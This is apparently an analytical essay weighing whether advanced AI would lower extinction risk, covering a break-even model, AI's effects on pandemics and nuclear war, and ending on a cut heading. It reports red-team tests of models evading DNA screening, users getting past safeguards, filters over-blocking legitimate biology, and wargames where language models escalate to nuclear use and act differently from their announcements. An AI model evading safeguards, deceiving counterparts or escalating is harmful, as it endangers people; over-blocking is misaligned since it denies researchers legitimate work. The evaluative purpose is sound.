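The break-even risk can never exceed r, because AI cannot remove more risk than there is. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity can therefore accept the argument over this period only if they believe other causes have more than a 10 per cent chance of doing so. Someone who thinks the AI risk is 0.5 per cent could accept the argument on Ord's figures, even with pf at 0.25.

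### Building it now or later

Few people who want to slow AI development propose that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposes delaying it until 2040 so that the world is ready. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite global ban, seem to favour building it eventually.

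The benefit of building AI now is much smaller if the alternative is to build it later. If AI would protect humanity whenever it arrived, building it ten years earlier adds only ten years of protection. A risk of 3.4 per cent spread evenly over a century comes to about 0.35 per cent in ten years. With pf at 0.25, the benefit is about 0.09 per cent.

This benefit has to outweigh whatever safety a delay would gain. Suppose that AI carries a 10 per cent risk now and would certainly remove all other risks. Waiting ten years would then improve humanity's chance of survival if it brought the AI risk below about 9.7 per cent. For a delay from 2026 to 2040, the AI risk would have to fall below about 9.6 per cent. With other risks at this level and the AI risk falling by a tenth each year, the best choice in Binder's model would be to wait more than 30 years, until the AI risk was about 0.3 per cent.

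Bostrom's concern with ordinary deaths strongly supports the opposite conclusion. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people will die over ten years. A 0.35 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 28 million expected deaths among 8 billion people, less than a twentieth as many. For people now alive, the case for building AI quickly therefore rests almost entirely on the prospect that it would cure ageing and disease. If AI made the world no safer from pandemics or nuclear war, Bostrom's results would hardly change.

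A delay can also fail to make AI safer. Bostrom lists several possible reasons, including that less scrupulous developers may continue in secret and that hardware may keep improving, which would make progress more explosive when the pause ends. A pause would also prolong the dangers from existing AI systems, which more advanced AI might have helped to control. If a ten-year delay left the AI risk at 10 per cent or raised it, building AI now would be safer. The choice between building now and later depends mostly on whether delay lowers the AI risk, and much less on the size of the other risks.

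### What the calculation leaves out

The model assumes that if AI fails to protect humanity, it leaves the other risks unchanged. But AI could make them worse, for example by helping people design pathogens. If it increased the other risks on average, pf would be negative, and building AI would make extinction more likely even if the AI itself never harmed anyone. The possibility of misuse also makes it hard to keep a and r separate. If a terrorist used AI to create a pandemic, one person might count it as an AI risk and another as a pandemic risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds it unclear whether Ord's 1 in 10 covers this kind of misuse or only AI systems that pursue aims of their own.

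The values of a, p and f also depend on one another. An AI that could prevent every war and stop every pandemic would need great influence over governments and laboratories, so it would do enormous damage if its aims were wrong. A more limited system that helps scientists develop vaccines would be much less dangerous but would reduce the other extinction risks by less. It would be a mistake to combine the protection that superintelligence might offer with the low risk of a system that only helps develop vaccines.

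People can also reduce the other risks without superintelligence. If better disease surveillance and arms control halved r from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent, the break-even risk for complete protection would halve too.

The choice of a century as the time period also matters. If other causes carry a 3.4 per cent extinction risk every century, humanity has about a 29 per cent chance of dying out within 1,000 years. Building AI that was certain to remove these risks for the whole period would then break even if the AI itself carried a 29 per cent risk of extinction. This comparison assumes that the alternative is to go 1,000 years without building it. Building it now instead of in ten years still adds only ten years of protection.

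High estimates of the other risks also support the argument less than they seem to. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that, across a range of modelling assumptions, pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If every century is very dangerous, surviving this one gains humanity little, because humanity will probably die out within the next few. AI that protected humanity for only one century would therefore be worth much less than AI that ended the danger permanently.

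Finally, the model measures only survival. A century of peace scores the same as one in which nuclear war kills a billion people, and curing diseases adds nothing to the score. A free society also scores the same as one in which a few people use AI to dominate everyone else. Someone could reasonably favour or oppose AI because of its other benefits or harms, whatever its effect on extinction risk.

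In the model, engineered pandemics account for about 97 per cent of the 3.4 per cent. AI that was certain to prevent nuclear war but did nothing about pandemics would break even at an AI risk of about 0.1 per cent.

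## Whether AI would make pandemics less likely or less deadly

By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics threaten humanity's survival far more than nuclear war does, so the claim about AI depends heavily on how AI would affect pandemics. AI could help people notice outbreaks sooner, develop vaccines and drugs faster, keep dangerous DNA from those who would misuse it, and protect themselves with better masks and cleaner air. It could also help someone start a pandemic. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which are much less capable than the superintelligence Bostrom has in mind.

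### Noticing outbreaks sooner

If infections double every four days, an outbreak detected 12 days sooner will have infected only an eighth as many people by the time it is found. AI could help by searching news reports, hospital records and genetic material in sewage for unusual patterns. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina says AI is fundamentally changing how people develop biosurveillance, the routine monitoring of populations for signs of disease.

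The start of the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that faster detection would not always save much time. On 31 December 2019, BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software looks for reports of outbreaks, warned its clients about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The city's health commission announced the cases the same day, but the World Health Organization did not declare an international emergency until 30 January. During that month, officials still had to find out how the virus spread and decide what to do. AI also can't analyse samples that nobody has collected, so it helps least in places with few clinics and laboratories.

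### Vaccines, antibodies and antivirals

In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Instant design would have saved only a few days out of eleven months, most of which went on testing the vaccine and preparing to make it in bulk.

Faster design matters more when a working design is hard to find. Researchers have spent decades on an HIV vaccine without getting one licensed. Suppose a vaccine against some new virus would take a year to design and another ten months to test and manufacture. If AI cut the design time to a month, the vaccine would be ready in 11 months instead of 22. AI could similarly shorten the search for antivirals, which stop a virus from multiplying, and for antibodies that doctors can give to people who are ill or at risk.

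Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its models were already speeding up the development of new treatments. It later tested this kind of ability in an exercise described in the *System Card* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Five teams, two with specialists in plant disease and three with general microbiologists, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise tested only planning, so it did not show whether any of the defences would work.

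*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise with the next version, which included a task about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports that used a less capable model. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The models evidently save researchers a lot of time but have not yet helped them produce plans that a laboratory could readily carry out.

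If AI makes ideas and plans quicker to produce, more of them will have to wait to be tested. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats how to check the many ideas AI is expected to generate as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

Automation may speed up some of that testing. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that fully automated, AI-driven research may be possible within a decade. Robots could then run experiments day and night. But a clinical trial has to follow people long enough to see who falls ill and who has side effects. AI might pick better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, without making a successful trial any shorter. Factories also need equipment and raw materials, and health services have to deliver the doses and persuade people to take them.

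Measures against misuse can also slow defensive research. Anthropic sells its most capable model as Fable, which is open to the public and has strict safeguards, and as Mythos, which has looser ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company reduced Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85 per cent because the model had been blocking too much harmless work. Fable 5 continued to block virology and toxicology, which vaccine and drug developers also need. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the safeguards mainly hinder researchers who don't apply or don't qualify.

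### Screening DNA orders

Many companies make DNA to order, and a criminal who has no sample of a virus might try to buy its genetic material. Companies can screen for this by checking the customer and the requested sequence before filling an order. AI could help companies recognise dangerous sequences that don't closely match any on their lists, but it could also help customers disguise them.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design orders that would get past screening and still produce a working virus. The model met all five of the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the score is very informative about real attempts, because the grading can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might.

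SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, ran its own test of screening evasion on OpenAI's latest flagship model. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused to help when OpenAI had switched off the model's separate filters. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards refused throughout.

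Companies may choose not to use better DNA screening software, and a buyer turned away by one company can try another that doesn't screen. Screening therefore works well only if governments require it in all the main producing countries. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, criticises gaps in American rules on DNA screening and on risky biological research. She was responding to Anthropic's disclosure of five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biology research. Anthropic blocked the work, though no law required it to.

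### Masks and clean air

Respirators, air filters and ultraviolet lamps can protect people from an airborne pathogen that nobody has identified yet. These work without a new design for each disease, so people could use them long before a vaccine is ready. AI might help engineers find better filter materials or plan the airflow through a building.

Design is a small part of the problem, though, because effective respirators and filters already exist. Governments have to pay for enough of them, store them and replace them as they age. Building owners have to install and maintain the filters, and workers have to wear respirators that fit. Advanced AI could make a large difference if it ran factories that produced respirators very cheaply, but that would depend on progress in robotics and manufacturing, and language models' success in biology is little evidence of such progress.

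### How much AI helps people make viruses

Laboratory trials offer the most direct evidence about misuse. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models that had no safety filters. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

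The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI got further through most of the work. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025.

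The study is weaker evidence about later models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For one of the core tasks, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 went on to use materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Many failures therefore came from wrong choices that better advice could have prevented, not only from a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

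AI helps much more when the work is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available, although the experts had no AI and much less time. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so users better at prompting could presumably have got more from them. Almost 90 per cent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

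On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work with viruses, experts average 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. But models' high scores on such tests did not lead to success for the novices in the laboratory trial. People who already have some training may gain more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that a university-level background in biology helps users ask precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials with novices underestimate how much AI helps the people most able to misuse it.

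### What forecasters expect

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimate for 2028 as 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent when experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

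The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also stopped users getting round their safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The Institute also asked about banning publication of the most capable models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model and remove its safeguards. These results support strong safeguards, but the reduction in risk does not count as a benefit of AI, since governments could require DNA screening without it.

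A second survey, which the Institute carried out around the laboratory trial, produced lower figures. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Jamie Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists overestimated most and superforecasters least. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They put the chance at 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

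Experts in the first survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Experts also disagreed about the starting risk. In the first round of the second survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

### What developers conclude

Anthropic uses separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use an existing weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the threshold for known weapons, and considers the remaining risk from these weapons "low, but still not negligible" with its safeguards in place.

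It concludes that the model falls short of the threshold for new weapons. The model produces few original ideas, performs poorly at strategic judgement and tends to make mistakes that only experts notice. No specialist who tested it rated its help as equal to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median score was 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. But Anthropic had already judged that its earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

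A developer has an interest in finding its product safe enough to sell, so outside opinions matter. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to have reached the threshold for new weapons, but says the conclusion relies too much on the subjective judgements of a few experts. Mowshowitz accepts the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, but doubts that Anthropic's methods would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology but not distinctly ahead of earlier ones.

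### Fewer deaths and a lower chance of extinction

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the threshold in the forecasts, kills about one person in 80,000. Preventing it would do great good, but would give us little evidence about extinction. Suppose that a far worse pandemic would kill 90 per cent of humanity, and AI-designed drugs halved the deaths. The drugs would save 3.6 billion people. But if the 800 million people who would have survived without them could have rebuilt, humanity would have survived either way. By contrast, giving 10,000 people in a remote refuge clean air and good respirators could prevent extinction, even though it would hardly change the death toll.

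Natural pandemics also matter much more for the death toll than for the risk of extinction. Better vaccines would save people from natural diseases as well as engineered ones, and AI doesn't make natural outbreaks more common. But Ord considers an engineered pandemic more than 300 times as likely as a natural one to cause an existential catastrophe, so protection against natural pandemics adds almost nothing to the argument about extinction.

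The evidence on misuse should also be separated into known and new pathogens. Making a known virus is a serious danger, but humanity has survived the diseases it already knows. The greater extinction risk probably comes from skilled groups developing something new, so Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is more relevant than a trial with novices. Better AI is also hardest to classify as good or bad when the pathogen is new, because what scientists learn in order to defend against it may help others create one like it.

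### Whether the benefits outweigh the added risk

The forecasts make it possible to calculate how much AI would have to reduce deaths in each epidemic to make up for causing more of them. If AI raised the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, there would be five times as many on average, so defences would have to prevent 80 per cent of the deaths in each one to keep total deaths from them the same. The table also gives the result if natural epidemics would have caused as many deaths as human-caused ones and the same defences worked against both. It assumes that AI does not change how deadly the epidemics would be without those defences.

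| Assumption about AI | Yearly risk, starting from 0.3% | Cut in deaths needed, human-caused epidemics only | Cut in deaths needed, including natural epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches top virologists on the written test | 1.5% | 80% | 67% |
| It makes novices five times as successful in the laboratory | 0.7% | 57% | 40% |
| It lets half of non-experts make influenza, with strong safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 25% | 14% |

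If natural epidemics would have caused ten times as many deaths as human-caused ones, then even after a fivefold increase in human-caused epidemics, cutting deaths across all epidemics by 27 per cent would keep the total from rising. AI that greatly shortened the wait for vaccines might well achieve that. It is therefore reasonable to expect that AI will eventually reduce deaths from epidemics, provided that safeguards hold and governments invest in trials and factories. This is still a forecast, because the studies measure faster planning and analysis, not lives saved.

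It is unclear whether AI would raise or lower the risk of extinction from a pandemic. AI might protect a small part of humanity from any pathogen, or it might help someone create one that people couldn't protect themselves against in time. The percentages in the table don't resolve this because they measure deaths. In the break-even model, the share of pandemic risk that AI would remove is best treated as a range that includes negative values, and the evidence does not justify assuming that the share is close to one.

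Several findings could narrow the range. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models would show whether better advice enables novices to finish the work. Jamie Parry and colleagues report a median forecast that 7 per cent of people with AI would succeed in such a trial, so a result near 25 per cent would be a strong warning. A model that reached Anthropic's threshold for new weapons would be a worse sign for the risk of extinction, especially if someone published its weights. Evidence of protection would have to come from results in the physical world. The most persuasive would be a vaccine or drug that reached mass use within a few months of the sequencing of an unfamiliar virus, or respirators and clean air in enough places to keep essential services running while people waited for a vaccine or drug.

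## Whether AI would make nuclear war and other disasters less likely

Preventing nuclear war would add little to the argument about extinction, but it could save billions of lives. The world has more than 12,000 nuclear weapons. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reports that Russia and the United States own nearly 90 per cent of them. About 4,000 are deployed, more than half of them ready to launch at short notice.

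AI might reduce the danger by filtering out false alarms, advising leaders in a crisis or checking that countries keep to arms agreements. In the most ambitious version of the claim, a superintelligent system would settle or prevent conflicts. But AI might also help countries find each other's hidden missiles. It might take over decisions that people now make, and become a cause of war itself.

### Fewer false alarms

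In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and did not report an attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. It explains that AI might catch them by comparing the infrared signal of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or by recognising the odd readings of a faulty sensor.

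In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing one such tool, software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The Pentagon was still looking for better tools in September 2026, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) quotes its complaint that existing ones "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". These projects show that armed forces want the technology, but not yet that it prevents false alarms of a nuclear attack. Strong evidence will be hard to get because nobody has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to rely on test launches and simulations. These may not include the unusual conditions, such as rare cloud formations, that could cause a false alarm.

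A better filter could also make people too ready to believe the alarms that remain. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a launch. Over a century, the risk of a launch is about 1 per cent. AI that removed nine-tenths of the false alarms would cut it to about 0.1 per cent, but only if officers stayed as sceptical as before. If they became ten times as likely to act on an alarm, the benefit would disappear. They would also usually be wrong to act, because if a real attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, about 99 in every 100 remaining alarms would still be false.

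### Time and advice in a crisis

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. AI could save some of that time. The Pentagon wants its new software to display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two.

Leaders could use any extra minutes AI gave them to telephone the other side, or they could launch sooner. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that the pursuit of faster reactions may leave people less time to decide. The surest way to gain time is to store warheads apart from their launchers, which doesn't require AI and would give a country hours to check a warning. China and India usually do this in peacetime, but Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch as soon as they detect an attack.

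SIPRI thinks AI is better at predicting where a missile will land than at inferring what an enemy leader intends, but advisers in a nuclear crisis mostly have to judge intentions. Petrov, for example, had to decide whether the Americans would really start a war that way.

Armed forces have tried AI advice mainly in conventional war. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. They say nuclear uses are "taking a back seat", although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Agahi treats the Iran war as a warning about relying on AI without checking the intelligence behind it. On 28 February 2026 a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. One error cannot show whether AI made such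 mistakes more or less common, but it does show that armed forces with AI can still act on bad information.

### Checking arms agreements

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had relied on each country's inspectors visiting the other's bases, which Russia now opposes. Morić and Korda propose using satellites instead. The two countries would keep the treaty's limits, exchange data, and open their missile silos as satellites passed overhead. AI would help count bombers in the images. To show that this is feasible, Morić and Korda present radar images of a Russian air base in which software has detected and classified the aircraft. Satellites could also count the warheads on a missile if its owner uncovered them, but could not distinguish real warheads from decoys.

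Verifying treaties is the most convincing of AI's peaceful uses, because software can already do some of the counting. But governments probably fail to agree for reasons other than a lack of counting methods. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the limits of the SALT II treaty until 1986 without on-site inspections, relying on satellites and other intelligence. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for another year. The following January, Donald Trump said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires," according to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that no long-term replacement was ready. Aerospace Corporation (2024) found a similar pattern in past talks on weapons in space, where people often blamed verification for failures that had more to do with politics and strategy.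 Better verification could help a government that wants a treaty persuade sceptics at home, but it gives an unwilling government no reason to sign.

### Finding hidden missiles

Software that can count missile launchers to verify a treaty can also find them for an attack. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, which is why countries hide missiles in submarines and move them around on lorries. Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND, an American research institute, warned that AI could make countries doubt that these weapons were safe from attack. A country that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, and may do so even if its fear is mistaken.

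SIPRI expects the most important retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, but thinks that smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Larger arsenals are harder to destroy completely. If AI gave an attacker a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 60 per cent if there were 10, but only 0.6 per cent if there were 100. On average, five of the 100 would survive to retaliate. This assumes that the attacker's successes are independent, which they would not be if a breakthrough in detection exposed every submarine at once.

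AI can also help countries hide weapons. Burdette's RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), recommends that American forces use AI for deception, and similar methods could produce better decoys for missile launchers. Nobody knows whether AI will do more to help countries hide weapons or find them. The danger may be greatest when one country is temporarily ahead. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) focuses on this kind of gap.

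Conventional attacks can also threaten nuclear forces. The United States uses the same satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so an enemy who disabled them with an AI-assisted cyberattack might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests that it is more cautious than its doctrine implies, but another government might be less cautious.

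### Automation and rivalry

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. China and the United States publicly agreed on this principle in November 2024. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds no consensus on what human control means. For example, a president might approve a launch after AI had selected the evidence, assessed the threat and drawn up the options. He would formally be in control but might have no practical way to question what he was told.

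The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the principle into working safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* urges every nuclear-armed state to review its protections against accidental or mistaken use.

Some governments may see an advantage in giving up control. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier experiments suggest that people may find a threat more credible if an automated system backs it, because the leader who made it is less able to back down. But a leader who is less able to back down also finds it much harder to correct an error.

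Rivalry over AI could itself cause a war. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), a book chapter by RAND researchers, discusses the risks that an escalating race for advanced AI poses to peace. A government that expected its rival's AI to make the rival unbeatable might attack before the system was finished. Relations between the nuclear powers are already poor. SIPRI (2026) reports in its yearbook that states increasingly rely on nuclear weapons, and Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals. These problems make dangerous uses of AI more tempting, although AI did not cause them.

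### Crises played by language models

Researchers can't test AI advisers in a real nuclear crisis, so they test language models in simulated ones. Rivera and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes that study, in which five models acted for countries in a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 options that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Their escalation followed no predictable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

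In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player about the replacement.

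| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 per cent of the games, but this figure does not measure the use of weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

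GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in all the games with one. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

The design probably encouraged aggression. Each game ended with a winner, and some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the recklessness may have come from playing that role faithfully. The models were also told to win a game, and they might behave differently if asked to help a president avoid a war.

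Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, asked AI models for advice instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation, and the team varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening force or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

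These rates are much lower than Payne's, partly because he counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. But a model with a 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them in only about a quarter of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length. Payne's models used them in at least 64 per cent of games. Competing against an opponent over many turns, or playing a leader with instructions to prevail, seems to have made the models far more likely to use nuclear weapons in any given turn.

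The models' advice also changed when the same question was repeated. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. On average, models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of their answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' actual policies, but inconsistent answers to the same question are harder to justify.

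Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. They cite a wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That comparison does not show how a leader would respond to a model's advice. A president might reject it, or ask for it only to support a decision already made. The percentages also cannot be used to estimate the chance of nuclear war, because no government has handed its decisions to these models and later models may behave differently. Still, the experiments give governments good reason not to assume that a model that seems cautious in ordinary use will stay cautious in a crisis. They are also evidence against the idea that AI advice is calmer than human advice simply because a machine feels no fear.

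### What a superintelligent system might do

Bostrom's suggestion that superintelligence could help countries coordinate remains conjecture, because nobody has built such a system. It might, for example, act as a mediator. If governments fight partly because they disagree about who would win, a forecast that both sides trusted might let them settle on terms similar to the war's likely outcome without fighting. But each government would have reasons to hide its plans and weaknesses from the mediator. A settlement can also fail because the stronger side may later break it, and the mediator's advice cannot prevent that.

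A system that enforced settlements might need the ability to disable countries' weapons, and developing that ability could be dangerous. If one country were about to acquire AI that could disable every other country's missiles, its rivals would foresee a first strike they couldn't retaliate against and might act before the AI was ready. Building and controlling the system jointly would avoid this, but rivals would have to trust one another far more than an ordinary arms treaty requires.

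### Protection that governments have to choose

Some uses of AI to prevent disasters need more agreement between governments than others. A vaccine developed with AI protects the person who takes it even if a hostile government refuses to use it, but preventing a nuclear war usually depends on what both sides do.

| Use of AI | How far it has got | Who has to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering false alarms | In development | One government |
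| Advice in a crisis | In use for conventional war, and tested in nuclear simulations | One government, though its rival's reactions also matter |
| Counting weapons from space | Software can count aircraft, but its use in a new treaty is only a proposal | Both rivals |
| Settling or preventing conflicts | Conjecture | All the nuclear powers, unless one imposes it |

Filtering false alarms is the most promising use because a country can do it alone and its rivals also benefit. But a country can also pursue the harmful uses alone, such as developing better ways to find its enemy's submarines.

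AI won't necessarily lower the risk of nuclear war just because it could. Suppose it would remove 60 per cent of the risk if all the nuclear powers used it well, but the chance that they will is only one in four. On average, it would remove 15 per cent. If AI also made hidden missiles easier to track, and this raised the risk by 20 per cent, the overall risk would rise slightly. These numbers are invented, but the existing evidence doesn't rule them out.

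### Asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in a million from asteroids and comets, 1 in 10,000 from supervolcanoes and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Together these total about 0.11 per cent, a thirtieth of his figure for engineered pandemics. Removing all three risks would do little to justify a substantial risk from AI.

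Asteroids are also the danger people understand best. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none is known to be on course to hit the Earth this century. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. AI can help spot asteroids in telescope images, but the main needs are more telescopes and spacecraft that are ready to launch.

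Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano from erupting, so prevention would require a new invention. Advanced AI might find a way to release the pressure safely, but this is pure speculation, and a mistake could set off the eruption. AI might also improve forecasts, although it would have no instrument records of such an eruption to learn from. Most deaths would probably come from failed harvests, because volcanic gases would dim the sun for years. Food stores and crops that grow with little light would save many lives. They would also help people survive the cold that might follow a large nuclear war, and governments can prepare them without advanced AI.

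Climate change could kill a great many people without threatening humanity's survival. Most of the technologies for cutting emissions already exist, including solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear power and batteries, but they are hard to pay for and build fast enough. AI could help by finding cheaper materials or managing electricity grids, though its data centres also use a lot of electricity. If AI made clean energy much cheaper, people would have a reason to adopt it even where their governments could not agree on a treaty.

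## Whether the claim about AI meets the condition

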